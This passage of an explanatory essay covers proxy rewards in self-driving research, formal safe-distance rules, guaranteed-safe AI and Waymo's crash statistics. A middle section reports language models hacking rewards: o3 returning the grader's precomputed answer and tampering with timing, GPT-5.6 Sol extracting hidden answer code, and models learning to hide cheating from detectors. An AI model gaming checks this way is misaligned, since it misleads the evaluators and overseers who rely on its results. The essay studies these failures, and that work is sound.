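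The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector on how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. For the average-speed proxy, the three detectors scored about 53%, 55% and 71%.

### Reward functions that favour a crash

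*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) looks for unintentional mistakes in other researchers' rewards, whereas Pan and colleagues wrote bad rewards on purpose. The paper reviews 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten of them closely, mostly with help from the original authors.

They devised eight sanity checks. The first four can show that a reward function is faulty:

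- It rewards habits instead of outcomes.
- It ranks two trips in the opposite order from the one people would choose.
- It tolerates too much risk.
- It contains a loophole that the software can learn.

The other four are warnings that an outcome may be missing from the reward, that an outcome may be counted twice, that the designers may have tuned the reward by trial and error, and that the publication may not describe the problem fully.

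Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

To check how reward functions rank trips, Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reward functions they examined closely, and seven of those nine scored the crashing car higher than the parked one.

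The check on risk finds the point at which driving and staying parked score the same. If p is the probability of completing the trip, then at that point:

score for parking = p × score for a completed trip + (1 − p) × score for a crash

Suppose parking scores 0, completing a 10 km trip scores 100 and crashing halfway scores −400. Driving and parking then have the same average score when the probability p of completing a trip is 0.8, or four completed trips for every crash. The car drives 40 km on those four trips and 5 km before the crash, so under this reward function, crashing once every 45 km is no worse than staying parked.

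Under even the strictest of the nine published reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car.

The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, but small errors in it would not account for a 2,000-fold gap. One of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real safety standards. More importantly, all nine came from research papers, so we cannot infer from them how companies had programmed the cars on public roads.

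Designers also have a practical reason to set a low crash penalty. The software crashes constantly early in training, and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

The researchers found no spectacular loopholes in the published work. They suspect that designers had caught them by trial and error, watching what the software learned and adjusting the reward until the behaviour looked right. All eight groups that described their design process worked this way. The method removes the faults designers happen to see, but a reward adjusted for one set of conditions may fail in another.

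Better rewards are hard to write, even for something as simple as progress towards a destination. If a taxi earns points for the share of each route it completes, one that always drops its passenger off halfway earns the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi. They suggest measuring every outcome in money, partly because US officials already put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death ($11.6 million per statistical life in 2020).

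Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving researchers paid too little attention to designing rewards. It adds that the objectives engineers write for conventional driving software have the same weaknesses.

### The brake light

Software can also learn to drive without any reward, by copying a person. Engineers record camera images and the driver's actions, then train a network to predict the actions from the images. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates how this can go wrong, using the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes.

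In the recordings, the dashboard light reliably shows when the driver is braking, so a network that can see it may learn to brake only when the light is on. If that network then drives the car and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, and the car keeps going. If engineers cover the dashboard in the recordings, the network has to rely on seeing the pedestrian instead.

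The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also report results from an earlier experiment in a realistic driving simulator. One network received the current view and the car's recent path, while an otherwise identical network received only the view. The network with more information was better at predicting a human driver's actions in recordings not used in training. But when it drove, it went little more than half as far as the other network, and averaged 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3 and 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but it did worse on all three measures.

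This is a form of distribution shift, because the network's own actions change what it later sees. It also resembles a bad proxy reward. Accuracy on unseen recordings is a standard way to check a network that learns by copying, but here the worse driver scored higher.

To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any combination of its inputs, then search for the combination that causes the expert's actions. They search either by asking an expert about situations where the candidate policies disagree, or by letting the candidates act and comparing their rewards. The second method doesn't require asking an expert, but it does require a good reward, so it has the difficulty that Knox and colleagues describe.

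*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the fix had worked in simplified settings where the researchers had added the misleading signal themselves. Researchers were still working on the problem five years later. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people look to steer a network towards what matters.

The same confusion can occur when software learns a reward from human judgements, a common way to train AI systems when nobody can write the reward down. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that researchers found it in three robot tasks, even after people had compared many pairs of attempts. The software had learned to reward something that merely accompanied what people liked.

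### Reward hacking in language models

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. For example, a model earns a reward when its code passes a set of tests, so passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that works.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports asking OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. o3 wrote a program that found the answer the marking software had already calculated, returned it, and made itself seem to finish almost instantly by interfering with the timing. o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs across one broad set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR suspects that being able to see the whole scoring program made the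 hacking more likely.

A network that controls cars on a ramp has no information about what its designers intended, but a language model has a great deal. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program matched the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. These results are evidence that reward hacking does not disappear once AI systems can recognise what people want.

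The driving studies did anticipate that stronger training on a flawed score could make behaviour worse. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning. In all four pairs, the second model exploited flaws in its tasks more often than the first, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was much larger on coding tasks than on others, perhaps because much of the training had used code.

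Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a still larger gap between two DeepSeek models. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

Pan and colleagues also expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless developers took countermeasures. The evidence is mixed. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming tests, more capable reasoning models from Anthropic cheated less. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists studies that support the prediction and others that contradict it. Rogero is more confident that capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. His examples include the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI models that were apparently trying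 to cheat on a test. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter.

A falling rate of cheating on a fixed test can be misleading, because cheating helps a model less on problems it can solve honestly. Thaman found that some models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Models also differ in training and design as well as capability, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer any general effect of size from comparing them.

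It is also unclear whether language models show phase transitions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether cheating rises smoothly or suddenly during training. In a coding experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that could rewrite their own tests tried to cheat and failed, went back to solving the problems honestly, and later cheated successfully. This resembles the traffic result in that a developer who checked during the honest period would have been falsely reassured. But these changes happened during training, while Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes.

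Their warning about detectors has held up better. They noted that a policy trained to satisfy a detector might learn to get past it. METR reports that OpenAI later saw this in language models, which sometimes cheated in ways that were harder to spot after being trained not to cheat. METR suggests using the detector to find loopholes and then closing them in the scoring program, which is close to what Knox and colleagues recommend for driving. When Thaman made a test environment harder to exploit, cheating fell by 88% and the models completed just as many tasks.

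### When cheating spoils the measurement

Reward hacking also makes it harder to find out what a model can do. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

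In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored runs with cheating.

| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
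|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as a success assumes that cheating is as good as solving it. METR relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This conclusion may well be right, but a long-term trend is poor evidence against a sudden change, as Pan and colleagues had warned. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

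### Watch time

Recommender systems on video and social media services are a commercial example of proxy rewards. A company may want its users to be satisfied, but clicks and minutes watched are much easier to measure. Pan and colleagues cite research which found that YouTube harmed user satisfaction by putting too much emphasis on watch time. They also cite an audit that linked YouTube's recommendations to extreme political content.

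This evidence comes from a real service, while the traffic evidence comes from a simulator. Pan and colleagues could calculate every car's commute in the simulator, but they give no figure for the lost satisfaction. A company can survey its users, but a survey answer is another proxy, since someone may enjoy an evening of videos and regret it a week later.

In this respect, general AI is closer to the recommender than to the traffic simulator. Once engineers notice the cars on the ramp, they can reward short commutes instead of high speed and check whether the cars merge. Developers of a general system can make similar repairs when a task has a checkable answer. But they have no measure like commute time for advice or research, where people may disagree about what a good result is.

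### Did it have to be traffic?

A sceptic could say that simulated traffic taught researchers nothing they couldn't have learned from other toy problems, and much of the evidence supports this. Pan and colleagues found a phase transition in their COVID simulation as well as in traffic, and de Haan and colleagues reproduced the brake-light problem in Atari games by printing the player's previous action on the screen. METR mentions an older case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which, as Rogero describes it, the boat circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Three of the four phase transitions occurred in traffic, but four of the nine proxies were also in traffic, and the researchers had chosen all nine.

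Driving has two advantages over most games. First, Knox and colleagues could compare reward functions with the crash rates of real people, and almost everyone agrees that a parked car is better than a crashed one. Riverraid has no such standard for how often a plane should explode. Second, driving produced a natural example of causal confusion. Researchers had to add the misleading signal to the Atari games, but in the driving simulator it came from the car's own recent path, which an engineer might reasonably include as an input.

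These advantages made the mistakes easier to recognise and measure but did not cause them, so reward hacking could also appear in language models that have nothing to do with roads. The standards, however, apply only to driving. A coding agent has no equivalent of the drunk teenager, so developers would have to agree on how often it may cheat or cause damage before they could run the same check.

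The studies also give only limited support to the wider argument that work on self-driving cars is preparation for long-term AI risk. Casper expected useful tools to come from making the cars succeed in practice, but none of these findings depended on a company putting a safe car on the road. Pan and colleagues used a simulator, and Knox and colleagues used published papers, correspondence with their authors and national crash statistics.

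## A formal rule for safe distance

Software that maximizes a reward can accept a crash in exchange for a quicker trip, and most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined penalized crashes far too little. Engineers can instead check the learned software's actions against a separate, fixed rule and override any that break it. The best-known rule of this kind for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it on behalf of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

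They wanted a rule that would allow formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise requirement. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, not just the cases someone has tested. Russell and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers have checked against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. But seL4 runs on a fixed, known machine, while a car drives on roads that its designers know only in part.

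RSS starts from five rules that any driving instructor would accept:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

A car that follows all five rules can still be in a crash. On a motorway with traffic on every side, it cannot stop a neighbouring car from swerving into it, and it could avoid that risk entirely only by staying parked. The guarantee in RSS is therefore that the car will never *cause* a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took this idea from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They then defined "reasonable" with numbers, such as how hard the car in front might brake.

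### Deriving the distance

Under the first rule, a gap is safe if the rear car would still stop in time after the car in front brakes hard without warning. The rear car takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, speeds up during that moment. It then brakes more gently than the front car.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (about 45 mph) |
| u | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
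| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Most the rear car accelerates while responding | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least the rear car brakes afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | Most the front car brakes | 8 m/s² |

A car that brakes steadily at rate B from speed u stops after u/B seconds. Its average speed while braking is u/2, so it travels u²/2B. In the example, the front car travels 20² ÷ 16 = 25 m.

While responding, the rear car travels vρ + ½aρ², or 20 + 1 = 21 m, and reaches a speed of v + aρ, or 22 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 22² ÷ 8 = 60.5 m, for a total of 81.5 m. The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances, 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. In general:

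d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes more gently, so once it is moving faster than the front car, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

When the gap falls below d, as it sometimes will in traffic, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a during its response time. It must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. This prevents a crash because the gap was just long enough when the response began. The car ends up either at a safe distance or stationary, so the same reasoning applies the next time the gap gets too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this argument to a whole journey by induction. The proof doesn't apply if another driver cuts in much too close, but that driver has broken the second rule and is to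 blame for any crash.

### When an assumption is wrong

The same equations show what happens if the car keeps a gap of 56.5 m and one assumption turns out to be wrong.

| What happens | Gap needed | Speed of the rear car on impact |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 56.5 m | No crash |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m | 6 m/s |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 76.7 m | 11 m/s |
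| Rear car takes 2 s to respond instead of 1 | 91 m | 17 m/s |
| Rear car brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 4 | 117 m | 16 m/s |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. A designer could assume a very high value for B, but the car would then drive too cautiously. In the extreme case, it would stay 81.5 m behind the moving car in this example, as if that car were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the choice determines what each driver may expect of the others.

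Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show how much the required gap depends on real conditions. Intel, which owned Mobileye, employed Weast and funded the research. For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, the required gap ranged from 1.4 m, when the rear car had far better brakes and grip, to 727 m, when the rear car was on ice and the front car was not. People would not use a car that kept a 727 m gap on dry roads.

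The proposed solution is to split the operating domain into small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and prove a safe distance for each. But the car can only estimate which region it is in. If it fails to detect ice, it may rely on a distance proved safe only for dry roads.

Koopman and colleagues also found crashes that the formula misses. Suppose a car with excellent brakes (8 m/s²) is doing 25 m/s behind a lorry with poor ones (4 m/s²) doing 20 m/s. If the car takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate, the formula gives a safe gap of 1.6 m, because the car would stop behind the lorry. But it would hit the lorry before either had stopped. It needs a gap of about 9 m.

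A safety proof has the form "if φ, then ψ", where φ stands for the assumptions. Ice and worn brakes make φ false. So does the lorry, because the original proof assumes that the rear car brakes more gently than the front one.

The other kind of failure is a badly chosen requirement, ψ. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must collect as much dirt as possible, and so keeps emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt. They add that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. In RSS, ψ requires only that the car not be to blame for a crash. If a pedestrian runs out from behind a van and the car could not reasonably have avoided her, the car has met its requirement even if she dies. That may be a fair standard for a court, but a city trying to reduce deaths also needs to know how often such crashes happen.

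The need for a proof also limits what the rule can require. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a front car to speed up slightly when another car approaches fast from behind. But the front car might also have to brake for a third car, and it couldn't do both. Their method checks cars in pairs, so they left this requirement out of the distance rule.

### What became of the rule

By 2019, Mobileye was using RSS in its test fleet of self-driving cars, according to Koopman and colleagues. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapted RSS for driver assistance, as a system that brakes early to keep a human driver at a safe distance. Its guarantee holds when everyone on the road complies.

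*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) lists other uses for RSS, including assigning liability, measuring safety and writing standards. It also describes RSS as a fallback, where a complex controller drives the car most of the time and a simple, formally verified one takes over when the gap becomes too short. The complex controller can then be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

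IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, sets out the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model should make, such as how hard they might brake. It doesn't prescribe the values, so two companies can both follow it and keep very different distances.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that Mobileye wrote the physics of RSS as equations but never put the rules into formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly fills this gap. It uses a theorem prover, software for constructing and checking proofs, to show that cars obeying RSS do not collide lengthwise, then extends the proof to code that runs in a simulator.

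These uses are signs that engineers find the rule helpful, but they aren't evidence that cars with RSS crash less often.

### Provably safe cars as a demonstration

David Manheim made RSS part of the case for preparation in a 2024 forum post, *proveably safe self driving cars*. He was responding to people who think formal proof is useless for AI that acts in the physical world and among people. He did not claim that formal proof would solve AI safety in general, and he conceded that he was adding proof to a "largely solved problem".

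His plan starts with low-level code that engineers can already verify. They would add sensors with known failure rates, then RSS to define safe driving. A neural network could still drive, but simple verified code would block any output that broke the rules, which would limit the harm if the network drove badly.

The post originally claimed that, if other cars obeyed the law, these cars would *have* accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A commenter objected that the road might be slippery, the software might misread the road's layout, or a pedestrian might behave unexpectedly. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, meteors and lightning. He also added "modulo assumptions" to the title at the suggestion of Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher. The revised claim was conditional on a long list of assumptions.

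Dietterich's own objection was that no one can prove that a car is safe in an open world, because the car would need a perfect measure of its uncertainty about things it has never encountered. He added that safe systems tend to become riskier as companies cut budgets and lose staff, which no proof about a car covers. Manheim accepted the general point but denied that it undermined his narrower aim of a car that doesn't cause accidents.

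Another commenter doubted that the blocking code could work, arguing that strict code would hardly let the car drive, while lenient code would allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that a car staying in its lane mostly needs a limit on its speed, which is easy to check. This is a good answer for following traffic, but a weaker one for the fifth rule, avoiding crashes that others start, which he called the most challenging. He pointed out that a guarantee of blamelessness generally doesn't require this rule.

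Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on provable safety, welcomed the post in one comment. In another, he listed ten ways that malicious people or AI systems could profit from controlling self-driving cars, including murder for hire, delivering explosives, insurance fraud and blocking roads. A car could keep a safe distance from others and still be carrying a bomb. Omohundro wanted manufacturers to supply computer-checkable certificates covering every level from software to society.

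Manheim thought hardware and software guarantees could deal with hijacked cars, but that other systems should look for terrorists. He argued that if we demand that nothing bad can ever happen, we must conclude that only a universal dictator is safe. Limiting guarantees in this way is reasonable for a car but less comforting for general AI, because the harms that worry people most often fall outside any single product's specification.

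Omohundro also argued that fines and prison are weaker deterrents when people can release harmful AI agents anonymously. He wanted ways to trace where an AI system came from, and infrastructure that even a malicious system could not misuse.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Omohundro had already helped to write a more general version of the idea. With Max Tegmark, he proposed "Provably Safe AI" in September 2023, and a larger group broadened it the following May, as bgold (2024) recounts in *Provably Safe AI*. The 17 authors of the broader proposal include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three parts:

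- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In RSS, the world model is the physics of braking plus the limits on what other drivers do, and the specification is that the car must not hit the one in front. Dalrymple and colleagues apply their scheme to cars in more detail. They suggest a ranked list of driving rules, a smaller set of core rules for a backup system, and monitors that check whether the car is still within its operating domain.

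Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that a guarantee can account for the model's errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, the bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but someone still has to find ε, and nobody knows its value in an unfamiliar situation.

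They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate world models must be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system, in a form nobody can audit. Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

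People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour, so they propose listing everything a person might do and proving the system safe for all of it. RSS does the same when it allows for any braking up to B. Such a list is harder to make for a chatbot, because a driver has only a few controls while someone who asks a chatbot for advice can do almost anything with the answer.

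Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, illustrate this with a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to microwave the food in a bowl, the child may choose a metal one. They want a filter that foresees this and changes the advice to a microwave-safe bowl, much as a car brakes before reaching stopped traffic. They admit that nobody can write every such constraint by hand. They also note that assuming the worst about people has tended to make automated systems too cautious.

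The main attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple launched at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in safety-critical fields. In late 2025, ARIA shifted effort from one of the programme's planned technical areas to mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists cybersecurity as the main application and Dalrymple as technical adviser.

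ARIA (2025) explained that AI might change society sooner than expected, so the programme had to make a difference sooner, and that information technology gives faster results. It also cited a US military research programme that had shown a decade earlier that formally verified software can be meaningfully secure. These reasons are practical and don't concede that the physical world is too hard to model, but the programme has still moved towards the kind of system where φ is easiest to state. If proof does become useful for advanced AI, verified software may have contributed more than verified cars.

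### What would replace distance and speed

Software is a good place to start because some of its requirements are exact. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that translates a program from one programming language into another. The new program must behave like the old one and have none of the listed types of security flaw. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write down what the program is for.

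A new program has no such reference. Suppose an AI has to write code that sorts a list of names, and the only requirement is that the output be in alphabetical order. Code that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The designer has to add that the output must contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times. That completes the requirement for sorting, but nobody can write a similar one for "a payroll system that treats staff fairly".

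Limiting what an AI agent may do is easier than defining good work, and RSS offers a useful structure for setting such limits. RSS keeps the car in a state from which it can still brake in time. Similarly, an agent could have permission to delete a database only while a tested backup exists. The backup is like the gap between cars, and restoring it is like braking. This works only for reversible damage. A backup doesn't help once an agent has sent private records to a stranger, so the rule has to block that action beforehand.

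| Part of the rule | Car | AI that writes software | AI that runs a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Gap and speed | Files, accounts and networks within reach; state of the backup | Temperature, pressure, quantities, DNA sequences ordered |
| What it assumes | Limits on braking and response time | The backup works and the access controls hold | The sensors work and the list of dangerous sequences is complete |
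| Safe response | Brake | Stop and restore | Stop the reaction or refuse the order |
| What it misses | Crashes that others cause | Working code that does the wrong thing | A harmful substance that nobody has listed |

A laboratory has more to measure than an office, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For an AI that searches for new substances, they propose a limit on how harmful a new molecule may be, but this is harder to guarantee because a sensor cannot measure harmfulness as it measures distance. They point out that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. The laboratory would have to learn those facts from experiments, and the guarantee could be no more reliable than the resulting data.

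## Waymo's crash record and how much driving proves a car safe

A proof about safe distances does not show how often a car crashes on real roads, where the proof's assumptions sometimes fail. The obvious way to measure this is to drive a long way and count the crashes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far cars would need to drive in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. At the time, Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles with 11 crashes and no deaths.

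### Three divided by the rate

If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, engineers need n to be so large that a car with rate F would have only a 5% chance of getting that far without a death:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F

To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below F per mile, self-driving cars would have to drive about n = 3/F miles without a death. The formula uses 3 because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

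This figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person dies, reaching the same confidence takes about 435 million miles. Driving that far would show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is modestly better takes far longer, because when deaths are this rare, two different rates can easily produce similar counts. Kalra and Paddock found that it takes roughly 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% lower than the human rate. Over that distance, about 124 people would die at the human rate and about 99 at the lower one. Detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

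| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

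As the last column suggests, counting crashes instead of deaths could be a shortcut. Bishop (2016) proposed this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, a mailing-list reply to the calculation, reasoning that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving. This works if software and people have similar kinds of crashes. But a car that never bumps the one in front and occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at 40 mph could crash less often than a human driver and still cause more deaths.

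The human death rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at about 1.34 in 2022. At the 2022 rate, the 275 million miles would fall to about 224 million without the cars being any safer.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not drive enough miles to prove their cars safe before releasing them. Waymo has since driven almost the full 275 million miles without a human driver, reporting 271.3 million by June 2026, about 100 million of them in the first half of that year. But it reached that total by releasing its cars. It started its public service in Phoenix in 2020, long before it had such a record, so it had to justify that decision with other evidence, which it organises in a safety case.

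### The record so far

Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 1,024 crashes in which someone reported an injury. Its own cars had 183, or 82% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer in which someone was seriously injured or killed. These figures include crashes that were entirely the other driver's fault.

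The next table breaks down most of the injury crashes by type. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for any error in the human benchmark.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
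| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69% to 91% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37% to 73% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

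Waymo does worst at avoiding rear-end crashes, often because another driver runs into the Waymo. Its software can brake for the car ahead, but it can do little to prevent a distracted driver from hitting it from behind.

Earlier studies in scientific journals also found fewer crashes, but over much less driving. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), Waymo's researchers reported 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction at intersections.

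Insurance claims give a second measure that does not depend on police files. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Against recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars alone do not explain the gap.

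### Building the human benchmark

Every percentage above depends on an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage data from the counties where it operates. It limits the data to passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, which its cars have only recently begun to use. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

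A driverless fleet records only its own cars and miles, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, the US figures were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the crash figure would make a driverless fleet look much worse than it was.

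Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, while federal rules require Waymo to report even minor ones. US officials estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, the estimated share that is reported. This raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Waymo's rate is 82% lower with the correction and would still be 74% lower without it.

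Waymo makes no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries. It also can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Its main cities get almost no snow.

### What independent researchers found

The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes by reviewing the self-driving crashes instead of raising the human figures. They read accounts of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes.

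Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars had 91% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle ahead. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that interval just includes no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes. The interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher, so this result is almost no evidence of a difference in either direction.

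Three of the study's limits bear on how far to trust it:

- Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, and some of the accounts were vague or heavily redacted.
- Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside, which reduces injuries without any better driving.
- Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and nobody had the data to compare miles on those roads alone.

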